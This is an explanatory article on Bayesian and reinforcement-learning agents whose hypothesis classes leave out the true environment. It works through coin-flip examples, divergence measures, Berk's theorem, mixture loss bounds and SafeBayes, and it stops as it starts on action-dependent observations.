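# Agents learning in misspecified environments: what happens when no hypothesis is true, and how divergence bounds measure the cost

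## What does it mean for an agent's hypotheses to leave out the true environment?

An agent that learns from experience usually starts with a set of hypotheses about how its environment works, and shifts its confidence among them as evidence arrives. The agent is *misspecified* when none of these hypotheses is true. Several fields study this condition. Statisticians speak of misspecified models, and Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, trace the central result of that tradition to a 1966 theorem by Berk. Economists began studying misspecification in the 1970s, with models of firms that hold erroneous theories of their environment. Theorists of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward) use the term "non-realizable" for the same condition. Researchers in agent foundations, who study what it means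 for an agent that is part of the world to believe and choose rationally, also use this term.

### An agent and a coin

Suppose an agent receives 0.55 of a token at the start of every round. It can keep the 0.55 or stake it on a coin flip that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Either way, it sees how the coin lands. The coin's bias, its probability of heads, is 0.5, but the agent is certain that it is either 0.3 or 0.6, and at the start thinks the two equally likely.

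*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the standard vocabulary for such problems. A *history* is the record so far of actions, observations and rewards, for instance "keep, heads, 0.55; stake, tails, 0". A *policy* is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action, or a probability for each action. An *environment* is a rule that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. The coin with its payoffs is a very simple environment because its probabilities don't depend on the history, though in general they can depend on all of it.

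The *value* of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward it collects there. Over 100 rounds, always keeping has value 55 and always staking has value 50. If there is no last round, the total could be infinite, so Leike and colleagues multiply the reward at each time by a discount weight, choosing weights with a finite sum, and divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights still to come. *Regret* is the reward lost relative to a stated comparison policy, normally the best policy for the true environment. Here the best policy is always keeping, so always staking has a regret of 5 over 100 rounds.

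The *hypothesis class* is the set of environments that the agent considers possible, and each member is a *model*. The coin agent's class has two members. A *prior* w gives each model ν a starting weight, and Bayes' rule turns it into a *posterior* after history h:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that model ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, taking the actions as given, and the sum runs over all the models in the class. The agent predicts with the *mixture*, the average of the models' predictions under the current weights. Before the first flip, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.45. Each head then doubles the odds of the 0.6 model against the 0.3 model, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. After a single head, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5. This is the true probability, which neither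 model assigns, but the next flip moves the prediction to 0.54 if it lands heads or 0.46 if it lands tails.

Since the agent's choice has no effect on what it sees, the policy it considers best is to stake whenever the mixture's probability of heads exceeds 0.55, which requires odds of more than 5 to 1 in favor of the bias of 0.6. Three heads at the start would be enough. Whatever the early tosses, nearly all the weight goes to 0.6 in the long run, and the agent keeps staking, losing an average of 0.05 per round.

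### Realizability, and the theorems that need it

A learning problem is *realizable* when the true environment μ belongs to the hypothesis class. The prior w has a *grain of truth* when w(μ) > 0. These properties differ when the class contains μ but the prior gives it no weight. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), however, defines realizability through the prior and treats "grain of truth" as the game theorists' name for the same property.

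A prior spread over a continuum, such as all biases from 0 to 1, can't put positive weight on the truth, because it gives every single bias probability zero. Statisticians instead use a weaker condition from a 1965 theorem by Schwartz. As Esponda and Pouzo state it, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, with nearness measured by KL divergence (defined below). The theorem also requires that statistical tests can reliably tell the truth from the alternatives.

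Papers also define misspecification differently. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) considers an agent that chooses among models of the average reward of each action, and calls the agent misspecified when no parameter reproduces the true averages. An agent whose models get only the spread of the rewards wrong is therefore not misspecified. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the truth must lie outside the closure of the class, so that no sequence of models approaches it. If a coin's true bias is 0.5 and an agent considers every bias above 0.5 but not 0.5 itself, its hypotheses leave out the truth but come arbitrarily close to it, so the agent is not misspecified in this sense. With only two coins in the class, any truth that is left out also lies outside the closure.

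Several familiar guarantees depend on the agent's hypotheses including the true environment. One is the merging of opinions theorem, which Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, describes in an interview on the podcast AXRP. It says that a Bayesian's predictions converge to what actually happens if one hypothesis in the prior describes the environment precisely. Leike and colleagues use a version for rewards. If the true environment has positive prior weight, then for any policy, the value that the mixture assigns to the policy converges with probability one to its actual value. The coin agent gives the true bias no weight, and the conclusion fails. The agent comes to value staking at 0.6 a round, although it still yields 0.5.

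Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game who each give positive probability to the others' strategies end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. Bandit theory, which studies problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees its outcome, has its own versions of this assumption. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, list the usual ones for bandits and reinforcement learning: that each option's outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the state of the environment changes by a constant law, that the outcome distributions belong to a known parametric family, or that the value function does.

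Even AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent and the most general in the literature, needs realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the prior. AIXI spreads its prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its *predictions* do well without realizability, in the sense that its total loss never exceeds that of any computable predictor by more than a fixed amount. They know of no such result for its *actions*, and the existing optimality proofs all assume realizability.

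### Bad priors and missing data

An agent may keep predicting badly because of a bad prior, even when its hypothesis class contains the true environment. Suppose the coin agent does consider the true bias of 0.5, but gives 0.6 a million times the weight. With this coin, the bad prior does little harm. Each flip moves the natural logarithm of the odds towards the truth by about 0.0204 on average, so roughly 680 flips cancel odds of a million to one.

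In other environments, the agent can do worse. Leike and colleagues describe a *dogmatic prior*, which puts very high probability on "hell", meaning zero reward for ever, as the penalty for departing from some fixed policy. As long as that policy earns tolerable reward, the agent sticks to it and never learns that there was no hell. In their example, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies, where one wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither knows what game it is in, but both have a grain of truth, meaning that their priors give the true environment positive probability. One agent repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and wins a third of the rounds, when it could win all of them.

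An agent can also have a good class and a reasonable prior but too little data. Ten flips are not enough to tell a bias of 0.5 from 0.6 with any confidence. More flips fix this, unless the agent's own choices keep it from seeing them. Suppose the rules change so that the agent sees the coin only when it stakes. If it is so sure of a bias of 0.3 that a trial stake doesn't seem worthwhile, it will keep its 0.55 every round and learn nothing, even if the true bias is 0.6. Economists call a settled pattern of this kind a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish it from misspecification because the players can have a correct model of the game and hold false beliefs only about situations that never arise.

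The agent whose only hypotheses are 0.3 and 0.6 sees every flip, so missing data can't explain its error. Changing its prior wouldn't help either, because no prior over those two models leads to a belief that stays at 0.5. The agent would need a hypothesis outside its current set.

### Why the truth is usually missing

With a coin the repair is easy, since somebody could add 0.5 to the class. The argument from agent foundations is that an agent in the physical world has no such repair available. Appel and Kosoy put it in terms of size. An exact description of the real world as a set of states with fixed transition rules would need an astronomically large number of states, and any family of distributions that included exact physics would be too large to work with, because the computational complexity of the world far exceeds the agent's own. An earlier statement is that of Diffractor and Vanessa,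 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Alex Appel and Kosoy again). The world contains the agent and has room for agents more complex still, so for them "the realizable setting is usually only a toy model". On AXRP Kosoy put the point more sharply:

> Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity.

By this she means that every hypothesis the agent can compute with is simple, so the agent gives probability one to the world's being simple, and the world is not. (This is a fault in the class. The dogmatic priors of Leike and colleagues are a fault in the weights.)

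Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the size argument in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment can simulate any algorithm, and each of its parts changes according to its near neighbours alone; their example is Conway's Game of Life. An agent is a finite patch of the environment that takes inputs and gives outputs. However large the patch, the environment has more capacity, and the agent observes only part of a world with infinitely many states. The result, which assumes an infinite environment, supports the claim that the agent cannot hold a full copy of its world. It concerns capacity and does not address priors, and it leaves open whether the agent can hold a correct hypothesis.

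Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and starting conditions, which could be short to write down, but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Its hypothesis class would then contain the truth in one sense. But Bayes' rule needs a probability for each observation from each hypothesis, and the agent cannot get one from a hypothesis whose consequences it cannot compute. So the argument that the agent is too small to contain the true environment still holds for hypotheses it can use, and those seem to be the ones that matter for learning.

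A second argument is based on self-reference. To model the environment in full detail, the agent would have to model itself in full detail, and, as Demski and Garrabrant say, an agent can't fit inside its own head. The same difficulty arises with other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain it with two players, Alice and Bob, who know the game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class H, but a strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H. If Alice's strategy does belong to H, then Bob's must lie outside it, so Alice's hypotheses omit her actual opponent. For example, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class that the first one considers, because AIXI is not computable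 even in the weak sense that its class allows.

Some classes do contain the best reply to any belief about their members. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Leike and colleagues give the example of all policies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on". Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, removes this property. Their general solution uses a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. It may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. They use the oracle to build a class that contains every computable policy and also the best policies for Bayesian agents who reason over the class.

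They call the problem solved, but ten years later Kosoy and Pathak still describe finding a class that is both general and natural as an open problem. They may disagree partly because of the computation required. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, only approximate it in the limit, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the agents in this framework need unlimited processing power. So self-reference alone doesn't stop a class from containing the true environment. But an agent with a finite computer can't use the known general solution, and the argument that its hypotheses leave out the true environment again rests on size.

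Some surroundings do not fit the definition of an environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points to cases where predictors, markets, users or institutions form expectations about an agent and respond to them. Suppose a dealer studies the coin agent's policy before the game, and brings a coin of bias 0.3 if the agent is going to stake and one of bias 0.6 if it is going to keep. For each policy, some ordinary coin matches what happens, but no single coin does so for every policy, so a class made of coins leaves out the truth however many it contains.

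The economists Esponda and Pouzo give two reasons why people hold wrong models, and neither requires a world bigger than the agent. One is bias, such as overconfidence or treating correlated pieces of evidence as independent. The other is deliberate simplification: people adopt a reduced model because the true environment is too complex to represent, or because they see only coarse signals of it. The coin agent could easily represent 0.5 but doesn't, and a learner is in the same position when an engineer gives it a small hypothesis class to make it run fast. The agent-foundations claim, that adding hypotheses never eliminates misspecification, is stronger, but the economists' reasons are easier to observe and are enough to make misspecification common.

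### How far away is a model?

That the truth is missing says nothing about how much is lost. If the class contained 0.501 the agent would do very well. Three measures of the gap between a true distribution P and a model Q come up throughout this subject. For outcomes x that one can list, they are:

- KL divergence: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]
- Total variation distance: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|
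- Hellinger distance: H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average amount by which the true distribution's log-probability for the data exceeds the model's, when the data come from the true distribution. It is measured in *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities. Like total variation, it ranges from 0 to 1 if it is defined with the factor ½, which Appel and Kosoy include and some authors omit.

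For a true bias of 0.5 and a model of 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204 nats per flip. Over 100 flips this adds up to about 2 nats, a likelihood ratio of between 7 and 8 in favour of the truth. Total variation is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, and the model overestimates the value of a stake by the same amount. The Hellinger distance is about 0.071. The table also includes the agent's other model and a two-headed coin.

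| True bias | Model's bias | KL(truth ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ truth) | Total variation | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0872 | 0.0823 | 0.2 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite | 0.6931 | 0.5 | 0.541 |

The two KL columns differ slightly for the nearer coins and infinitely for the last. If the coin is fair and the model is a two-headed coin, the first tail refutes the model, and the divergence is infinite. If the coin is two-headed and the model is a fair coin, the divergence is only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the model's excess log loss on each flip. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. The order of its arguments matters, and the distribution that generates the data goes first.

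By all three measures, 0.6 is nearer to a fair coin than 0.3 is, but the measures don't always rank models the same way. If the true bias is 0.1 and the models are 0.01 and 0.25, the model of 0.01 is nearer in total variation, at 0.09 against 0.15. It is farther in KL divergence, at 0.144 against 0.072, because heads turn up one time in ten and the model gives them a probability of only one in a hundred. The model of 0.25 is also nearer in Hellinger distance, though narrowly. A Bayesian who had only these two models would end up believing in 0.25, the one with the lower KL divergence.

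## What does a Bayesian learner believe and predict when every hypothesis is false?

The agent that considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.6 becomes almost certain of 0.6, although the coin is fair. This is a simple case of a theorem that Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the agent's actions don't affect them, then under certain conditions nearly all the posterior weight ends up on the closest models, meaning those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. When the class contains the truth, the truth is the only closest model because its divergence is zero. Otherwise there may be several, and Berk gave an example in which belief never settles among them.

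### Why belief goes to the closest models

The proof is short when the class is finite. Let P be the true distribution of a single observation, ν* a closest model, and ν a model that is farther away. Call the difference between their divergences the gap, g = KL(P ‖ ν) − KL(P ‖ ν*), which is positive. After observations x₁, …, xₜ, Bayes' rule gives

ln [w(ν | h) / w(ν* | h)] = ln [w(ν) / w(ν*)] + Σ ln [ν(xᵢ) / ν*(xᵢ)]

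because the denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for both models and cancels. The prior contributes one fixed number. Each observation then adds a log-likelihood ratio, whose expected value under P is

E ln [ν(x) / ν*(x)] = E ln [P(x) / ν*(x)] − E ln [P(x) / ν(x)] = KL(P ‖ ν*) − KL(P ‖ ν) = −g.

By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by t converges to −g with probability one. The odds on ν against ν* are therefore the prior odds times exp(−t(g + εₜ)), where εₜ goes to zero. These odds shrink exponentially. Since there are finitely many models, the total weight on the models that aren't closest also shrinks exponentially.

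The speed at which belief converges depends on the gap between the models' divergences from the truth, and that gap can be small even when both models are wrong. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a signal that takes the value *a* two thirds of the time, and an agent whose models put that probability at 4/5 or 1/2. The divergences are 0.049 and 0.057 nats. (Liang's lecture notes give them in base-10 logarithms, as 0.021 and 0.025.) Belief converges to the 4/5 model, but because the gap is only 0.008 nats, moving from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes nearly 900 observations on average.

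Esponda and Pouzo state a version of the theorem for a continuum of models. It requires a compact parameter set, densities that vary continuously with the parameter, likelihood ratios that stay within an integrable bound, and a prior density bounded away from zero. For any closed set C of models that includes none of the closest ones, the weight on C is at most a constant times exp(−t(ρ − εₜ)), where ρ is the smallest gap in C.

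The proof requires the law of large numbers to hold uniformly over the class, and enough prior weight near the closest models to offset the weight on C. In Esponda and Pouzo's sketch, "near" means a gap below ρ/2, which yields only half the exponent they state. Replacing ρ/2 with a small enough fraction of ρ brings the exponent as close to ρ as one likes, but makes the constant larger.

Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which belief converges to a single model, again without assuming that the model is correct. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to model classes that cannot be described by finitely many parameters. For these classes, the rate of convergence depends on the prior weight near the closest models and on the size of the class, measured by its entropy. Esponda and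 Pouzo credit White (1982) with showing that maximum likelihood, a non-Bayesian method that picks the model that makes the data most probable, converges to the same limit.

### A belief that settles and one that never does

Suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers biases of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The divergences are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511 nats per toss, so the agent's belief concentrates on 0.6, the bias with the smallest divergence. If 0.6 and the next closest model, 0.3, start with equal weight and 100 tosses give exactly 50 heads, the odds on 0.6 against 0.3 are (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 794 to 1.

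The odds still depend heavily on luck at this stage. With 55 heads they exceed 400,000 to 1 against 0.3, but with 45 they are only 3 to 2. In about 14 per cent of runs there are 44 heads or fewer, and the agent favours 0.3. After 1,000 tosses the odds against 0.3 are typically around 10²⁹ to 1, and the agent favours 0.3 in fewer than one run in 2,000.

Such odds don't show that 0.6 is a good model. If those 1,000 tosses include 500 heads, they are about 700 million times as probable under a bias of 0.5 as under 0.6. The agent never makes this comparison, because Bayes' rule only compares models in the class. Liang gives a starker example, in which an agent believes that a signal takes the value a with probability either q or 1 − q, where q is known and greater than one half. If the agent then sees only a's, it becomes ever more certain that the probability of a is q, and therefore that the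 other value will appear with frequency 1 − q, even though that value has never appeared.

In an example from Berk, which Esponda and Pouzo work through, the agent's belief never settles. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75 and are equally far from the truth. Each tail triples the odds on 0.25, and each head divides them by three, so from an even start the odds are 3 to the power of tails minus heads. The log odds therefore follow a random walk with equal steps up and down and no drift. With probability one, such a walk passes every level and returns to zero infinitely often. The agent therefore keeps moving between being almost sure of 0.25 and almost sure of 0.75 forever, under any prior that gives both models some weight.

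It doesn't spend much time in doubt between the two, either. After 100 tosses the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of one model or the other in 62 per cent of runs, and after 10,000 tosses in 96 per cent. If it can keep its 0.55 or stake it on heads, it stakes throughout the stretches when it believes in 0.75 and keeps throughout the others. Equal weights on the two models would predict the fair coin exactly, and the agent passes through them again and again without staying there. (Some non-Bayesian rules look for the best mixture of models instead of the best model.)

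An exact tie is a special case. If the second model is 0.749 instead of 0.75, belief converges to the single closest model. But the drift is only about 0.0013 nats per toss, and random swings typically outweigh it for roughly the first 700,000 tosses. An agent that sees fewer tosses than that behaves much as if the tie were exact.

### A bound on the mixture's predictions

A belief that swings between two wrong models looks like a poor basis for prediction. By one standard it is not so bad. *Logarithmic loss* charges a predictor −ln p when something happens to which it gave probability p. Write M(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ) for the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence. None of the terms is negative, so M is at least as large as any one of them, and taking logarithms gives, for every model ν in the class,

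−ln M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln ν(x₁…xₙ) + ln [1 / w(ν)].

The left side is the mixture's total loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the successive predictions. On any sequence whatever, then, the mixture loses at most ln [1/w(ν)] more than ν does. To compare both with the truth, add ln P(x₁…xₙ) to each side and average over sequences from the true source:

KLₙ(P ‖ M) ≤ min over ν of { KLₙ(P ‖ ν) + ln [1 / w(ν)] }

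Here KLₙ is the divergence between distributions over the first n observations, and it equals the sum of the expected divergences of the n successive predictions.

If the class contains the truth, the first term on the right is zero for that model, and the mixture's total error never exceeds ln [1/w(P)]. If it doesn't, the total error can grow without limit, but it can't exceed the closest model's total by more than a constant. With four equally weighted models of the fair coin, the total over 100 tosses is at most 2.04 + 1.39 = 3.43 nats. Over 10,000 tosses it is at most 205.5 nats, or 0.0206 per toss, compared with 0.0204 for the 0.6 model.

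The agent with models of 0.25 and 0.75 does better than its bound. Either model alone has a divergence of 14.4 nats over 100 tosses, which gives a bound of 15.1, but the mixture's divergence is only about 10.6. On each run the agent gives more weight to whichever model happens to fit the tosses better, and this beats a fixed choice of either one. The advantage grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, so the advantage per toss shrinks towards zero.

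The argument assumes nothing about the true source, so observations can depend on each other and the source can change over time. But the bound is relative to the best model in the class, so if that model loses a tenth of a nat more than necessary on every observation, the mixture may too. The bound also limits only the total loss, so particular predictions can still be bad. It gives no guarantee relative to a model with zero prior weight, which includes every individual bias when the prior is continuous. Most seriously, it applies to logarithmic loss and doesn't guarantee good decisions. The agent that is certain of 0.6 comfortably satisfies the bound but still stakes when it should keep.

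### When the class is a continuum

The continuum needs a different argument, and Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, supply one. They let the truth be any member of a set Φ that is larger than the hypothesis class Θ. By "regret" they mean a predictor's expected extra logarithmic loss over the closest model in Θ, which is a loss in prediction and not in reward. Their question is how small a predictor Q can keep this regret in the worst case:

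min over Q, max over P in Φ, of { KLₙ(P ‖ Q) − min over ν in Θ of KLₙ(P ‖ ν) }

(Just below this definition the paper prints "argmax" for the closest model, where it needs "argmin", as in its later equations.)

Feder and Polyanskiy (2021) and Painsky and Feder (2021) give the answer for sequences. The worst-case regret is the maximum, over all priors on Φ, of the information that the data carry about the source minus the source's average divergence from Θ. Because of the subtracted term, the maximizing prior puts nearly all its weight on Θ or just outside it, so the regret is usually about the same as if the truth were in the class.

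Vituri and Feder prove a similar result for predicting a single new observation from a batch of earlier ones. In their numerical example, the class contains all biases from 0.25 to 0.75. The worst-case regret of the 1,000th prediction is 0.9816/2,000 nats if the true bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and 0.9798/2,000 nats if it must lie in the class. One exception they cite is a class that has one free parameter but whose immediate surroundings have infinitely many. For that class, the known lower bound on the total regret grows like ln n and the known upper bound like (ln n)².

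The predictor that achieves these figures is a mixture over Φ. An agent whose hypotheses are all in Θ can't form it, so Vituri and Feder also calculate the regret from mixing over Θ alone. For the same class of coins, the worst-case total regret over a sequence of any length is only about 0.3 bits (0.2 nats) higher than if the truth were in the class. They derive a similar constant increase for smooth parametric classes in general, under regularity conditions that hold in the interior of the class. Asymptotically, the best prior is the Jeffreys prior (proportional to the square root of the Fisher information), as it is without misspecification.

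So not knowing which model is closest adds little to the learner's loss. For 1,000 tosses and the class of biases from 0.25 to 0.75, their formulas give a worst-case regret of a little over 2 nats. If the true bias is 0.9, the closest model is 0.75, and its divergence from the truth over those tosses is 72 nats. The regret grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, while the divergence grows in proportion to that number.

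A mixture can also predict much better than the closest single model. Vituri and Feder consider a source that almost always repeats its last symbol, and a class that contains only independent tosses with a fixed bias. In the limit where the source always repeats, it can produce only two sequences, all ones or all zeros. The closest single model has a bias of 0.5, which loses a full bit on every symbol. But a mixture over all biases soon concentrates on the bias that matches the sequence, and then predicts almost perfectly. This helps when the only goal is good probabilities, but a similar effect does harm in linear regression.

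### Classification: a prior with too many lucky models

The continuum version of Berk's theorem needs a uniform law of large numbers, which can fail in an infinite class. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford built a problem in which a Bayesian doesn't get near the best classifier in its class, however much data it sees. The task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, that a fair coin decides. Each classifier in an infinite list outputs its own binary feature of the case.

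In one version of their construction, a single good classifier errs at random on 20 per cent of cases, and every other classifier errs on 35 per cent. These bad classifiers are all correct on the 30 per cent of cases that are easy. On the remaining hard cases, each is correct with probability one half, independently of the other bad classifiers.

A classifier is not a probability distribution, so the agent has to convert it into one. The usual way is to assume that the best classifier errs at the same rate on every case. The model is misspecified because some cases are easy and others are hard. The closest model is still the good classifier with an error rate of 0.2, but some of the infinitely many bad classifiers will, by luck, have made no mistakes so far.

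After 1,000 cases, about 700 of them hard, a bad classifier has a perfect record with probability 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, so the first one with a perfect record is typically about 2⁷⁰⁰ places down the list. The priors in Grünwald and Langford's theorem fall off slowly, roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier, so this classifier's prior penalty is about 700 bits. The good classifier has almost no prior penalty, but with 200 errors in 1,000 cases it loses 722 bits on the labels, or H(0.2) = 0.722 bits each, where H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ). On average, the bad classifier is therefore ahead by 22 bits, and the lead grows in proportion to the number of cases. It still has only an even chance of being right on the next hard case, and as it makes errors, another bad classifier from farther down the list overtakes it.

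The same comparison works whenever twice the bad classifiers' error rate is less than H of the good one's. The gap between the Bayesian's error rate and the best one is largest when the best is 0.2, where the Bayesian's can come arbitrarily close to 0.361. Grünwald and Langford prove that this happens with a probability that approaches one as the data grow, both for an agent that uses the most probable classifier and for one that averages over the whole posterior. They also prove that a simple rule, which minimizes a known upper bound on the error rate, converges to the best error rate for every prior that gives each classifier some weight, so the data are sufficient to find the good classifier.

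If the list were finite, Berk's theorem would apply and the posterior would concentrate on the good classifier. In the infinite list, each bad classifier eventually fits the data poorly, but at every sample size there is another that has so far fit well by chance.

The bound on the mixture also holds. Whenever the averaging Bayesian errs, the mixture has given the true label a probability of at most one half, and so has lost at least one bit. The bound limits the total loss to about 0.722 bits per case in the long run, which limits the errors to 72.2 per cent of cases. Grünwald and Langford also prove this limit, which is higher than the 50 per cent error rate expected from tossing a coin.

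### Regression: good probabilities and bad estimates

The classification problem is artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in simulations with ordinary linear regression. Their models predict a quantity Y as a weighted sum of the first p of up to 50 or 100 input variables, plus Gaussian noise with constant variance. The agent starts with standard priors on p, the weights and the variance.

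In the control experiment the models are right, and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise of variance 1/40. In the other experiment, a fair coin decides the type of each data point. One type is exactly zero in every input and in Y, and the other follows the same formula but with noise of variance 1/20. The overall noise variance is still 1/40, but it is zero at some points and 1/20 at the others, which no model in the class allows for.

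The closest model is very useful. It has the right four inputs with the right weights and the smallest possible squared error, and its variance of 1/40 correctly predicts the size of that error. The added points lie exactly on the line the agent is trying to find, so one might expect them to help.

When the models were right, standard Bayesian averaging did very well, and equally well whether the agent considered 50 inputs or 100. With the added points it did badly. The posterior moved to models with many more than four inputs, the squared error was high, and the agent expected its errors to be smaller than they were. It eventually recovered, as expected from Berk's theorem with finitely many inputs, but took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen conjecture from this that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs. A uniform prior over the number of inputs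 made no visible difference. Common alternatives, such as cross-validation and the information criteria AIC and BIC, also had serious problems.

This agent predicts better than even the closest model by logarithmic loss, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. In their design, models with very different coefficients predict nearly the same value when all the inputs are zero but disagree elsewhere. A mixture of many overfitted models can therefore give narrow predictions at zero and wide ones elsewhere, which resembles the true pattern of the noise. No single model in the class can do this, so the mixture achieves lower logarithmic loss by keeping its weight on bad models.

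For a single model with weights β and variance σ², expected logarithmic loss and expected squared error are tied together:

log loss = squared error / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

For any fixed variance, the model in the class with the lowest logarithmic loss also has the lowest squared error. The formula behind this holds for members of the class, and a mixture of Gaussian models is generally not Gaussian and so not in the class. The mixture bound therefore limits the mixture's logarithmic loss but implies nothing about the squared error of its average prediction. It doesn't guarantee that a Bayesian with the wrong noise model will find the best regression line, though the formula might lead one to expect this.

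### Raising the likelihood to a power

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to give the data less influence. The *generalized posterior* with learning rate η is

w_η(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) · ν(h)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. For the coin with models of 0.3 and 0.6, η = ½ turns odds of 794 to 1 into 28 to 1 but doesn't change the limit. In the classification example, η = 0.95 reduces the good classifier's 722 bits to 686 and leaves the lucky one's handicap at 700 bits, so the good classifier is now ahead. The smaller η is, the more luck a model needs to make up for a low prior weight.

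Raising likelihoods to a power η between 0 and 1 when updating loosens the mixture bound on logarithmic loss, though not by much. The bound still holds with ln [1/w(ν)] / η in place of ln [1/w(ν)]. (An average of probabilities is never less than the average of their η-th powers, raised to the power 1/η. Multiplying these inequalities over successive observations gives the result.) With four equally weighted models and η = 0.4, the fixed term rises from 1.39 to 3.47 nats.

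The right η depends on the truth, which the agent doesn't know. Choosing the η whose mixture would have predicted the data best gives values near 1, because the bad mixture does well on logarithmic loss. *SafeBayes*, an algorithm that Grünwald introduced in 2012, replaces the mixture's logarithmic loss with the expected logarithmic loss of a single model drawn at random from the current generalized posterior. For each η on a grid, it goes through the data in order and adds up these expected losses. It then selects the η with the smallest total.

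The two criteria differ in whether one averages the models' probabilities and then takes the logarithm, or takes the logarithms first and then averages them. They agree when the posterior is concentrated on models that make the same predictions. When the posterior is spread over models that disagree, a model drawn at random from it predicts much worse than the mixture, and SafeBayes chooses a smaller η.

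In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the models were right and far better when they were wrong. When points carrying almost no information were added to make up half the data, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given squared error, as one would hope. In a simpler polynomial version with 100 data points and a true regression line of zero, it chose a learning rate of η ≈ 0.4.

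The theory behind it is less complete. Grünwald's theorem guarantees that belief concentrates on the closest model, but only for the average of the posteriors at every sample size so far, and only if the ratio between any two models' densities has a fixed upper limit. Gaussian regression has no such limit, so the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to learn whether real data cause the same trouble.

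They also say that an agent interested only in logarithmic loss should stay with standard Bayes. SafeBayes is for tasks where the closest model does well but the mixture may not, such as squared-error prediction in a linear model. It doesn't bring the agent any closer to the truth than its best hypothesis. For the fair coin and the hypotheses 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, belief still converges to 0.6 for any fixed η above zero, only more slowly.

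## What changes when the agent's actions decide what it observes?

So far the agent's choices have had no effect on the tosses it sees. Suppose instead that the dealer tosses a coin with a bias of 0.3 whenever the agent stakes and one with a bias of 0.6 whenever it keeps its 0.55. The agent sees every toss but believes that there is only one coin, with a bias of either 0.3 or 0.6. If it always keeps, 60 per cent of the tosses land heads and it becomes certain that the bias is 0.6, which makes staking look better. If it always stakes, it becomes certain that the bias is 0.3, which makes keeping look better. The agent's beliefs and actions depend on each other, so we have to work them out together.

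### Solving for belief and behaviour together

Let P(· | a) be the true distribution of observations after action a, and ν(· | a) the distribution under model ν. If the agent takes action a in a share σ(a) of rounds, the *action-weighted KL divergence* of ν is

K(σ, ν) = Σ σ(a) · KL(P(· | a) ‖ ν(· | a))

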